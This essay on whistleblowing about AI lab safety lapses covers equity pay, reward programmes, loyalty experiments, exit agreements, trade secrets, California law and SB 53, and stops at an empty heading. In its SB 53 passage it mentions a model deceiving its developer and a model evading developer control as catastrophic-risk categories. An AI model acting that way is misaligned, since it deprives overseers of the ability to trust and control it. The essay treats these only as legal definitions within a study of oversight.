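A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. If a company inflates its share price by misreporting its results, employees with options profit for as long as nobody finds out. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for signs that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They studied 784 shareholder suits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. The control group was companies in a standard executive pay database that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016).

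Posner (2016) gives the main averages for options granted to ordinary staff:

| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| During misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
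| During misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

Comparing the misreporting companies with their own earlier and later years removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as industry. Much of the gap with the control group disappears in this comparison. During the misreporting, these companies granted 0.87 percentage points more than the control companies, but their own grants had risen by only 0.32 points from the years before. They were therefore already granting 0.55 points more beforehand, if the control figure is a fair baseline for those years too.

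The last two rows relate more directly to silence. Companies where nobody blew the whistle granted 78% more options than those where somebody did. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47%. But companies that pay heavily in options may differ in other ways. For instance, their staff may be more optimistic about the company and slower to suspect it of wrongdoing.

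Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees, finds several aspects of the results puzzling, and asks for further research to rule out other explanations. For example, companies short of cash may both manipulate their financial results and pay staff in options, and managers who have inflated the share price may find options a cheap way to pay people.

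*Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested both explanations on 9,508 company-years of data from 2004 to 2016. Companies whose ordinary staff held more options did more to make their earnings look better, and neither cash shortages nor overvalued shares accounted for the link. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the result. The link supports the idea that options affect what ordinary employees will go along with, but because the study measured earnings management, it does not show whether options stop people from reporting.

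AI labs pay in shares to attract staff, and the shares would have the same effect on a potential whistleblower whether or not managers intend them to keep people quiet. The amounts are also larger than in the options study. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at its opening price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which implies about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. If the $232 billion figure uses the $83 price, employees held about 15% of the company. That 15% includes shares as well as options, so it is only roughly comparable with the 6.14%.

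### Shares as a reason to speak

Equity could also make whistleblowing easier. An Anthropic employee with an average holding could have sold about $4.4 million of shares on the first day of trading. Someone with that much money can pay a lawyer and does not need another job in the industry. Losing their remaining shares would still hurt, but much less than losing their only savings. This seems to me the most plausible way a listing could help oversight.

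 No study has tested it at sums of this size, however, and recent hires with little vested stock would benefit least.

A second counter-argument is that long-term shareholders lose heavily if the company causes a disaster, so they have reason to want its safety tests done properly. The fraud data offer little support for this. When Dyck and colleagues grouped employees who had large option holdings with investors and others who had money at risk, the group was no more likely to expose fraud. But holdings counted as large if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee, and the average at Anthropic is several thousand times that.

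The effect of options may depend on how soon they vest, which the options study could not observe. In the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 managers how they would respond to a fraud, varying how soon their options vested and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among managers whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. When vesting was far off, those with worthless options were more willing. The paper also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which people with stock they could sell freely were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. Having to hold shares may therefore give people a reason to stop the damage early.

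Half of the managers who held options said they would sell their stock, given the chance, if they discovered the fraud. Selling before reporting could be illegal insider trading if the information would matter to investors. An AI lab employee who wants to sell shares to become financially independent of the company therefore has to do so before learning of a serious lapse, or risk being accused of insider trading in response to a report.

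Even a patient shareholder's interests differ from the public's. Suppose skipping a test adds $1 billion to a company's value by bringing a release forward, but carries a 0.05% risk of a disaster that destroys the $1.5 trillion company (these figures are invented). The expected loss to shareholders is $750 million, so a shareholder who cared only about money would skip the test, however many other people the disaster harmed. At a risk of 0.1%, the same shareholder would want the test done but still prefer raising the problem privately with management to reporting it to a regulator.

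### How a skipped test differs from accounting fraud

These datasets would rarely include a skipped safety test, because shareholders sue when a share price falls, and the fraud study included only suits that produced a substantial settlement. A lapse that caused no accident and did not affect the share price would not lead to a lawsuit. Employees exposed 17% of the externally exposed cases, but this figure covers only frauds that came to light, and the studies do not measure how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. The figure therefore does not show how likely an employee who sees wrongdoing is to report it.

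Accounting fraud also tends to be exposed eventually, because invented profits never turn into cash. If a company skips a safety test and no accident follows, nothing similar may ever expose the lapse. Analysts and short sellers can study published accounts for signs of fraud, whereas outsiders have no comparable record of a lab's testing. Employees may therefore be the source for a larger share of known safety lapses than of known frauds, even if they report a smaller share of the lapses they see.

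The wish to avoid legal liability, which motivates some fraud whistleblowers, is largely missing in AI. Dyck and colleagues thought it had played a part in 35% of the cases with named employees, since people who help with a fraud can face prosecution. An engineer who goes along with a shortened evaluation usually runs no such risk. On the other hand, stock options reward silence about fraud because the fraud props up the share price, and most skipped tests in AI don't support the price so directly. It is unclear whether this weaker link offsets AI employees' much larger holdings.

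### What rewards have achieved

Reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty their information produces. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries to test whether such rewards affect employee whistleblowing. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so many frauds there qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. In three settled cases in the sample, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

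Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the paper tested other explanations for the gap in employee whistleblowing. Heavy regulation did not explain it, and neither did flatter management structures, in which more staff can see what executives do. Weak suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, which counts against the worry that rewards mainly attract false claims. The gap in employee whistleblowing is statistically significant, but it seems to rest on about seven employee whistleblowers in 17 healthcare cases, a count inferred from the reported percentages.

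Legal protection had no such visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, yet their share of exposures fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. This is weak evidence that protection fails, because the data end in 2004 and auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would have reduced employees' share even if they had reported as often as before.

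The SEC's present programme, which began in 2011, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions collected. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Investigations take years, so most of those awards were for earlier tips, but very few tips can end in a payment. Only four of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied used a legal process that could have rewarded them, so the modest role of money in that sample (27% of cases) is weak evidence of what a well-funded programme would do. They recommend a reward programme for AI, possibly with higher percentages than the SEC's because AI employees may be giving up very lucrative careers.

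In Givati's (2016) economic theory of whistleblower rewards, as Beri and Baker summarise it, the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the rule and with what the whistleblower personally loses by reporting. The reward must stay below the fine, because otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation, collect a reward larger than the fine and split the difference. False reports do harm when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

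Heyes and Kapur (2009) show that the best policy also depends on why people report. An employee who wants a clear conscience may be satisfied just by reporting. One who wants the lapse corrected will report only if the regulator is likely to act, so spending on investigators may encourage that person more than spending on rewards. A reward may decide whether someone with a family and a large unvested grant reports. Some worry that payment displaces moral motives, but the experimental evidence on this conflicts.

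### An illustrative payoff

Suppose an employee has $2 million in unvested equity and thinks there is a 50% chance of losing it after reporting a skipped test. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the report leads to a $1 million penalty, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, and that a hypothetical reward programme pays the employee 30% of it. The expected reward is 20% of $300,000, or $60,000, so reporting would leave the employee $940,000 worse off on average.

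Raising the percentage cannot fix this. Even if the programme paid out the entire penalty, which is more than Givati's rule permits, the expected reward would be only $200,000. With a 30% reward and a 20% chance of success, the penalty would have to rise to about $16.7 million for the employee to break even.

Now suppose the law sets the penalty as a share of revenue and the other figures stay the same. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Dina.

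| Penalty | Reward if successful | Expected reward | Expected gain or loss after equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 | −$940,000 |
| 0.1% of turnover ($16.3 million) | $4.9 million | $978,000 | −$22,000 |
| 1% of turnover ($163 million) | $48.9 million | $9.8 million | +$8.8 million |

For an employee with $2 million at stake, a penalty of 1% of half a year's revenue turns a large expected loss into a large expected gain. Some employees have far more at stake. Someone with $20 million in unvested shares would have an expected loss of $10 million and would still come out slightly behind.

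These averages also leave out risk and delay. If losing the equity and winning the reward are independent, there is a 40% chance that the employee loses $2 million and receives nothing, whatever the size of the penalty. The chance of any reward is 20%, and depends on the regulator establishing a violation. A dismissal could come within weeks, while the reward could take years. Some of the False Claims Act cases took five or ten years, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a ten-year wait would cut the expected reward in the last row from $9.8 million to about $3.8 million.

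## Experiments and surveys on loyalty and the decision to report

An employee with no money at stake may still keep quiet about a skipped test, because reporting it means accusing coworkers and embarrassing a company they may believe in. Psychologists have tried to measure how much this kind of loyalty affects reporting, mostly with online volunteers and once with tens of thousands of US government employees.

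### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that a potential whistleblower has to trade fairness, which requires treating everyone equally, against loyalty, which requires giving one's own group special treatment. They ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

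In the first study, 83 people said whether fairness or loyalty mattered more to them, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, ranging from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness. Average willingness fell from 5.32 when the culprit was a stranger to 4.27 when it was a close relative.

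To test whether the values cause the difference, Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Willingness to report then averaged 4.98 in the fairness group and 4.47 in the loyalty group, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. A repeat with 151 people found a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. In the original experiment, the gap was about 0.7 points when the culprit was a friend and 0.1 when it was a stranger. The larger effect among friends matters for a six-person test team, whose members probably know each other well.

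Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had either reported someone or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a much stronger reason than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72 out of 10), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.55 against 4.51). People may, however, pick the nobler-sounding reason afterwards. In the last experiment, which came closest to observing behaviour, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers. They then saw sloppy work supposedly done by a previous participant and said whether the researchers should block that person from future studies. The fairness group was again more willing to report, by 0.37 standard deviations, but the culprit was an anonymous stranger and participants risked nothing by reporting.

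None of these experiments included a group that wrote about neither value. The gaps could therefore mean that thinking about loyalty discourages reporting, that thinking about fairness encourages it, or both.

Later experiments with similar essays had weaker results. In *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025), the fairness groups were slightly more willing to report, but the overall difference was not statistically significant in either the experiment with 393 participants or the one with 192. The effect seemed to depend on how recent the offence was. When the 192 participants believed that a fellow worker had broken the rules 24 hours earlier, willingness to report averaged 5.41 in the fairness group and 4.44 in the loyalty group. When they believed it had happened 12 months earlier, the averages were 4.76 for fairness and 5.09 for loyalty, which was not a significant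 difference. Van Houwelingen and colleagues argue that people think more abstractly about distant events, which directs their loyalty towards larger groups such as society. If so, an employee who learns of a skipped test a few days before a release has to decide when loyalty is especially likely to discourage reporting.

### Intentions and actions

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. Of these, 3,770 had seen direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Among those witnesses, 1,764 had reported it to someone able to act, 1,312 had told nobody, and most of the rest had told only friends, relatives or co-workers. The wrongdoing was mostly waste, and only 4% of it involved a danger to public health or safety.

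Dungan and colleagues then tested 14 factors together to see which distinguished the people who had reported from those who had told nobody. The table gives the change in the odds of having reported for each extra point on the survey's scales.

| Factor | Change in the odds of having reported |
|---|---|
| Concern for people outside the agency | +32% |
| Understanding which official bodies handle reports | +16% |
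| Belief that the agency treats people fairly | +13% |
| Fear of reprisal | no detectable change |
| Loyalty concerns | −12% |
| Importance placed on anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | −17% |

Of the people in these two groups, 57% had reported. From that rate, one extra point of concern for others corresponds to a reporting rate of about 64%, and one extra point of loyalty to a rate of about 54%. The effect of doubt is discouraging for whistleblowing at AI labs, where a skipped test often leaves ambiguous evidence.

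Loyalty was the strongest predictor of what these employees said they would do in a hypothetical case. It was a much weaker predictor of what they said they had done, and its effect was only marginally significant once Dungan and colleagues controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Fear of reprisal was also associated with weaker intentions to report, but not with less reporting.

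This difference between intention and action is common. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intending to report than to actually reporting. Studies of intention, including most of the loyalty experiments, therefore probably overstate these influences. The meta-analysis also found that people were more willing to report wrongdoers close to them, which conflicts with the Mechanical Turk results. One possible reason is that people have better evidence about those they work with.

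People also overestimate how often they would speak up. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange (2012) in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. But Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complains that researchers have kept repeating the worry that intentions may not match behavior while doing little since 2005 to test it.

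The federal figures on action have their own weakness because employees described their motives after the event. Someone who said nothing may attribute their silence to loyalty. Someone who reported and suffered for it may have become more afraid of reprisal, which could hide fear's deterrent effect on others.

### Rewards and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) avoided both problems by creating wrongdoing in a laboratory. They assigned 471 participants to be members of small firms or of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team tasks designed to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's shared fund, which benefited the employees and took money from the public. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager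 $7.

The experiment varied three conditions. Some employees received $5 for reporting. Some knew that the public could respond to a whistleblower with a smiling or frowning face. In some sessions, the public did not know that the manager's crime cost them anything. The percentages of employees willing to report were as follows.

| | Neither | Reward only | Public reaction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
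| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Each figure is based on about 26 employees, so small differences mean little. But when the harm was hidden, rewards raised reporting by about 36 percentage points, and the prospect of public judgment lowered it by about 15. A skipped safety test resembles the hidden case. If no accident has happened, the public sees no injury, and the whistleblower may expect to look like a troublemaker. When the harm was visible, rewards raised reporting only if the public could also react. Butler and colleagues had not predicted this and can only guess at the reason.

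Employees whose teammates had contributed more to their earnings in the opening tasks were less willing to report the manager, perhaps because they felt indebted. Colleagues at an AI lab have helped make each other rich, so a similar feeling could be much stronger there. The experiment provides little evidence on whether a reward could overcome that feeling when the sums are in the millions.

A reward can also make reporting feel worse. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some of them money to report absences. The offer could make employees less likely to report, which Fiorin attributes to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. A reward for exposing a lab may therefore be easier to accept if the penalty falls on the company rather than on the colleague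 who ran its tests.

### Colleagues, company and mission

An employee of an AI lab may feel loyal to the colleagues who would take the blame, to the company, and to its stated mission, which is typically to make advanced AI safe or beneficial for humanity. These loyalties can conflict, but the studies mostly measure them together. The federal loyalty scale, for instance, combined worries about getting someone into trouble and damaging friendships at work with worries about the agency's reputation.

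Loyalty to colleagues has the most support as a reason for silence, based on the experiments in which the culprit was a friend. But it may encourage reporting when the culprit belongs to another group. For example, members of a close test team might readily report a product manager who cut their schedule, since they could count on each other's support.

Loyalty to the company can also lead employees to speak up. An employee may raise a lapse with management now because they think it will do more damage later if it stays hidden. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) in which prompting people to think about loyalty to their group made them more willing to report. In the federal data, whistleblowers who thought their agency was fair were more likely to keep their reports internal.

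The effect of loyalty to a mission on reporting is less clear. Van Houwelingen and colleagues asked 355 people to judge two whistleblowing dilemmas. Among those who valued loyalty highly, people who identified more with all humanity found whistleblowing more acceptable, though the relationship was small and correlational. In an ordinary company, loyalty to humanity is a reason to report. Sophie Zhang, whose 2020 memo accused Facebook of tolerating political misuse of its platform, described being torn between the company and the world. An employee who believes that an AI lab's success will protect the world may feel no such conflict, and may keep quiet out of loyalty to humanity.

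### The mission argument for silence

Such an employee might reason that other companies will build powerful AI whatever this one does, and that this one is more careful than they are. The employee might also believe that if the skipped test were exposed, the company would lose customers, researchers and influence with governments, and a more reckless company would take the lead, putting the public in greater danger than the skipped test did.

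This argument is sometimes right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 4% if the careful lab leads and 5% if its rival does, and that exposing the lapse would raise the rival's chance of leading by 2 percentage points. That shift would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall risk (2% of the one-point difference). If exposure also got the lapse corrected, and this lowered the overall risk by 0.1 points, the benefit would be five times the harm. But if the risk under the rival were 20%, the shift would add 0.32 points, and silence would be safer.

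The argument therefore holds only if the companies differ greatly in care, the lapse is fairly minor, and publicity would change which company leads. Insiders are badly placed to judge the difference in care, because they know about some of their own company's lapses and almost none of its rivals'. If staff at each of three labs believe their own lab is the most careful, at least two of the three groups are wrong, and all three may keep quiet for the same reason. The lapse is also evidence about the difference in care, since a lab is safer than its rivals partly because of the tests it actually runs.

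Even when the argument holds, it mainly counts against going to the press. A report to the board doesn't drive away customers, and neither does a confidential report to a regulator unless it leads to a public penalty. An employee who believes in the mission has good reason to try these first. The decision is harder when they fail and only publicity is left.

The argument leaves out that silence also harms careful labs, because outsiders cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one if staff at both never report anything. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he first became interested in whistleblowing because of the race between AI companies. Competitors that would all prefer to slow down can cooperate only if they believe each other's promises about speed and safety, and those promises are easier to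 believe if insiders would expose a broken one.

The argument becomes an excuse when an employee stops considering how serious a lapse is and relies only on the company being better than its rivals. That reasoning would justify skipping one test or all of them, because some other company will nearly always seem worse. An employee can guard against this by deciding beforehand which lapses would be serious enough to report, and to whom, since someone who cannot name any has stopped weighing the risks.

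### People who joined because they worry about AI

Many lab employees took the job because they think AI is dangerous, and they may be more willing than most people to report a lapse. The best evidence for this is the federal survey, in which concern for others was the strongest predictor of reporting. The scale used to measure that concern included questions about the importance of public service and one about making "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", so it partly measured commitment to a public mission. Dungan and colleagues admit that answers to the last question could reflect loyalty to the agency instead.

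However, a federal agency rarely has a reckless competitor that could take over its work. Its employees can serve the mission by exposing a fault without worrying that someone worse will benefit, so the result may not carry over to AI labs.

Past cases also offer some support. Beri and Baker found moral motives in most of their whistleblowers, and AIWI's collection includes former OpenAI researchers who spoke publicly about safety. But such cases omit equally worried colleagues who kept quiet. Some worried employees resign instead, like the Anthropic researcher whose departure went viral. If employees who doubt the company tend to leave, those who remain will be the ones most convinced by the mission argument.

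None of these studies measures loyalty to the mission among AI lab staff. The argument that such loyalty keeps people silent relies on reasoning and on experiments about narrower loyalties. The argument that it leads them to speak up relies largely on correlations from government agencies. I find the second argument somewhat better supported for internal reports, where the first has little force, but I would not extend it to reports to the press.

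Researchers could check directly, and fairly simply, whether the mission argument affects behaviour. They could ask lab employees how much more careful they think their company is than its rivals, then describe a skipped test and ask whether the employees would tell the board, a regulator or a journalist. If the argument does affect behaviour, the employees with the most faith in their company should be especially reluctant to tell the journalist, but much less reluctant to tell the board.

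### What lab employees have told AIWI

AIWI has surveyed lab employees about reporting, though not about the mission. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, summarised the early results when introducing Koch:

- Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half lacked confidence in their own ability to tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern.
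- None was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Labenz didn't say how many people responded, which matters most for the unanimous answer. If ten people answered and none had confidence in regulators, up to about a quarter of all lab staff could still have such confidence, even if the ten were a random sample. With a hundred respondents, the share could be up to about 3%. AIWI's background research doesn't make up for the missing number, because Koch described it as conversations with about 170 governance researchers and "some insiders".

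The respondents were also volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. People who distrust their employer may be more likely to answer questions about whistleblowing, which would exaggerate distrust among staff generally, although the most frightened employees may not answer at all. Distrustful employees may also be more likely to have looked for the company's policy, in which case staff generally are even less likely to know about it than the respondents were.

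AIWI has an interest in the results, because each of the four findings makes its support service and its campaign for published policies look more necessary. Labenz has donated to AIWI, helped it raise funds and signed its campaign. He also says that OpenAI dropped him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he took concerns to the board. None of this makes the answers false. *Call on AI companies* reports similar findings from AIWI's interviews, in which many current and former employees did not know, understand or trust the internal channels. Transformer later reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy, so awareness may have improved since, at least there.

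A newer AIWI survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI may be unable to compare companies, though it says it does not intend to. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only lab employees should be able to answer. Cautious employees might notice that AIWI contradicts itself by promising not to collect metadata while also saying that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

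The federal data suggest that publishing AI labs' policies might do little on its own to increase reporting, even if most lab staff do not know their company's policy. Employees whose agencies had taught them about their rights and how to disclose wrongdoing were no more likely to have reported it, although those who did report were more likely to do so within the agency. Employees who understood what the official bodies do with reports were more likely to have made one. AI lab staff may likewise need a regulator they expect to understand them more than they need a better-publicised hotline.

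## Contracts, company policies and laws on what insiders may disclose

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included a broad duty of confidentiality and a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused risked losing vested equity. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, even if they relied only on public facts.

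Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign its exit terms and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Few people could afford to do that, and anyone who signed to keep their equity gave up the right to complain about the terms. When the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts.

The law did not change when the company withdrew the terms. The legal research group LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that American law generally lets adults sign away their rights, so another lab could have introduced the same terms the next day. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before a court rules, and even one who is likely to win could lose.

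In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them came from activity that was still legal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

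According to Transformer, OpenAI's agreements made the news again in July because they appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Lawyers for a group of insiders had written to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rule that such contracts must exempt reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The insiders had to rely on a rule written to protect investors because no comparable rule existed for AI safety.

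### Trade secrets and the security case for secrecy

A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. Examples include training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution.

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) has given employees immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or private safety groups, though it probably covers disclosures to a lawyer who works with such a group. It also does not cover reports of something dangerous but legal, and it does not protect employees from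 dismissal.

The fact that a team skipped a test is probably not a trade secret, since a competitor would gain little from knowing it, but a broad confidentiality agreement would still cover it. The supporting records are more likely to contain trade secrets, such as the lab's methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Trade-secret law may therefore allow an engineer to allege that the test was skipped but not to publish the records that prove it.

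There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help a criminal or a foreign government reproduce it. The best evidence about a biology test may be a log of questions about pathogens and the model's answers, and insiders should not send that log to a newspaper.

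Compartmentalisation protects such material by limiting who can access it. Suppose 400 of a lab's 3,000 employees can open the folder of biology results, and the lab cuts that group to 12. The chance that a hacker who takes over one randomly chosen employee's account can open the folder falls from 13% to 0.4%. But 388 people who might have noticed that the results for the final version were missing also lose access, and if one of the remaining 12 reports the omission, the lab has a short list of suspects.

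These figures are invented, and little is public about how finely labs divide access to information among their staff. Bommasani and colleagues list access controls and insider-threat detection among the practices that could protect model weights, but say it is unclear whether leading developers use them. A lab could tightly restrict access to its weights while letting most staff see whether each safety test had been run. Security is a much stronger reason to restrict access to the weights than to a list of completed tests.

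A lab can dismiss an employee who copies confidential files as proof for breaking its rules on confidential material, whatever the files contain. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 and gave mishandling sensitive information as the reason. California's two main whistleblower statutes protect employees who disclose certain information, but neither mentions a right to copy documents.

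### California's general whistleblower law

Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, the protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, even if that belief is wrong.

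The employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The list does not include private safety groups or the press. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for people whose work is finding problems with models.

The section also forbids an employer to retaliate because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". A lab that suspects six people therefore breaks the law if it punishes one who said nothing, or if it punishes all six. Employees may also refuse to take part in a violation, which could help an engineer whose manager asks them to sign off on a test that never took place.

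Section 1102.5's largest weakness is that it does not protect reports of lapses that broke no law. It also leaves employers free to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an employee might be immune from a trade-secret lawsuit under federal law and still lose the job. The maximum civil penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per employee for each violation, about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, although an employee who wins can also claim other remedies.

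### SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made it illegal for AI companies to break many of their safety promises (full text in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025*). Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework for its frontier models. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

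Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework might not have violated any statute. In the discussion below *Call on AI companies*, a representative of AIWI wrote in 2025 that staff who reported such a breach had no protection unless company policy gave them enforceable rights. Under SB 53, the largest developers violate a state statute if they fail to follow their frameworks, so section 1102.5 now protects any California employee who reports such a failure to a lawful recipient. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff not covered by its own, narrower scheme.

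The narrower scheme protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. The definition probably covers evaluators who run biology tests, but not an engineer who notices in a computing log that no test ran, or an outside biologist working as a contractor. When a test goes wrong, the lab is also likely to suspect the covered employees first.

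A covered employee can make a protected report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated its duties under SB 53, which include following its framework. These reports can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but again not to private safety groups or the press.

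The danger ground does not require any broken law, but it sets a high threshold. The risk must be that the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
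- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI criticised an early draft for excluding a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the enacted list still appears to exclude such a model. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The violation ground is much more useful than the danger ground for reporting a skipped test. Tests show whether a model is dangerous, so an engineer whose team skipped one may have no evidence of a specific danger. But the engineer can compare what the team did with what the company promised in its framework. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which is true of the danger ground but overlooks the violation ground.

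The protection for reporting violations of the act also covers reports of false statements. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it followed its framework. If the summary described a biology test that nobody ran, the company could have violated the act twice. An executive who reasonably and honestly believed that the test had taken place would have a defence to the false-statement charge, but the company would still have failed to follow its framework.

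How much the violation ground covers depends on what the company has promised. A missing test is a clear violation if the framework commits the lab to testing every final version for biological risk, but if the framework only requires "appropriate" testing, the engineer has to argue about what was appropriate. The penalty gives companies a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Companies have 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and justify the change, so the version an employee reads online may no longer be in force. A model trained below the computing threshold could fall outside the framework duty, though the danger ground still applies to smaller models from the same developer.

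SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The developer must give covered employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. If an engineer reports a shortcut approved by a vice-president, the board should therefore hear about it. However, the act does not require the investigator to be independent.

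SB 53 bans contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making these reports, and its whistleblower chapter has no trade-secret exception like the one in section 1102.5. But federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a catastrophic danger without alleging a violation would be wise to leave trade secrets out.

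### The European rules

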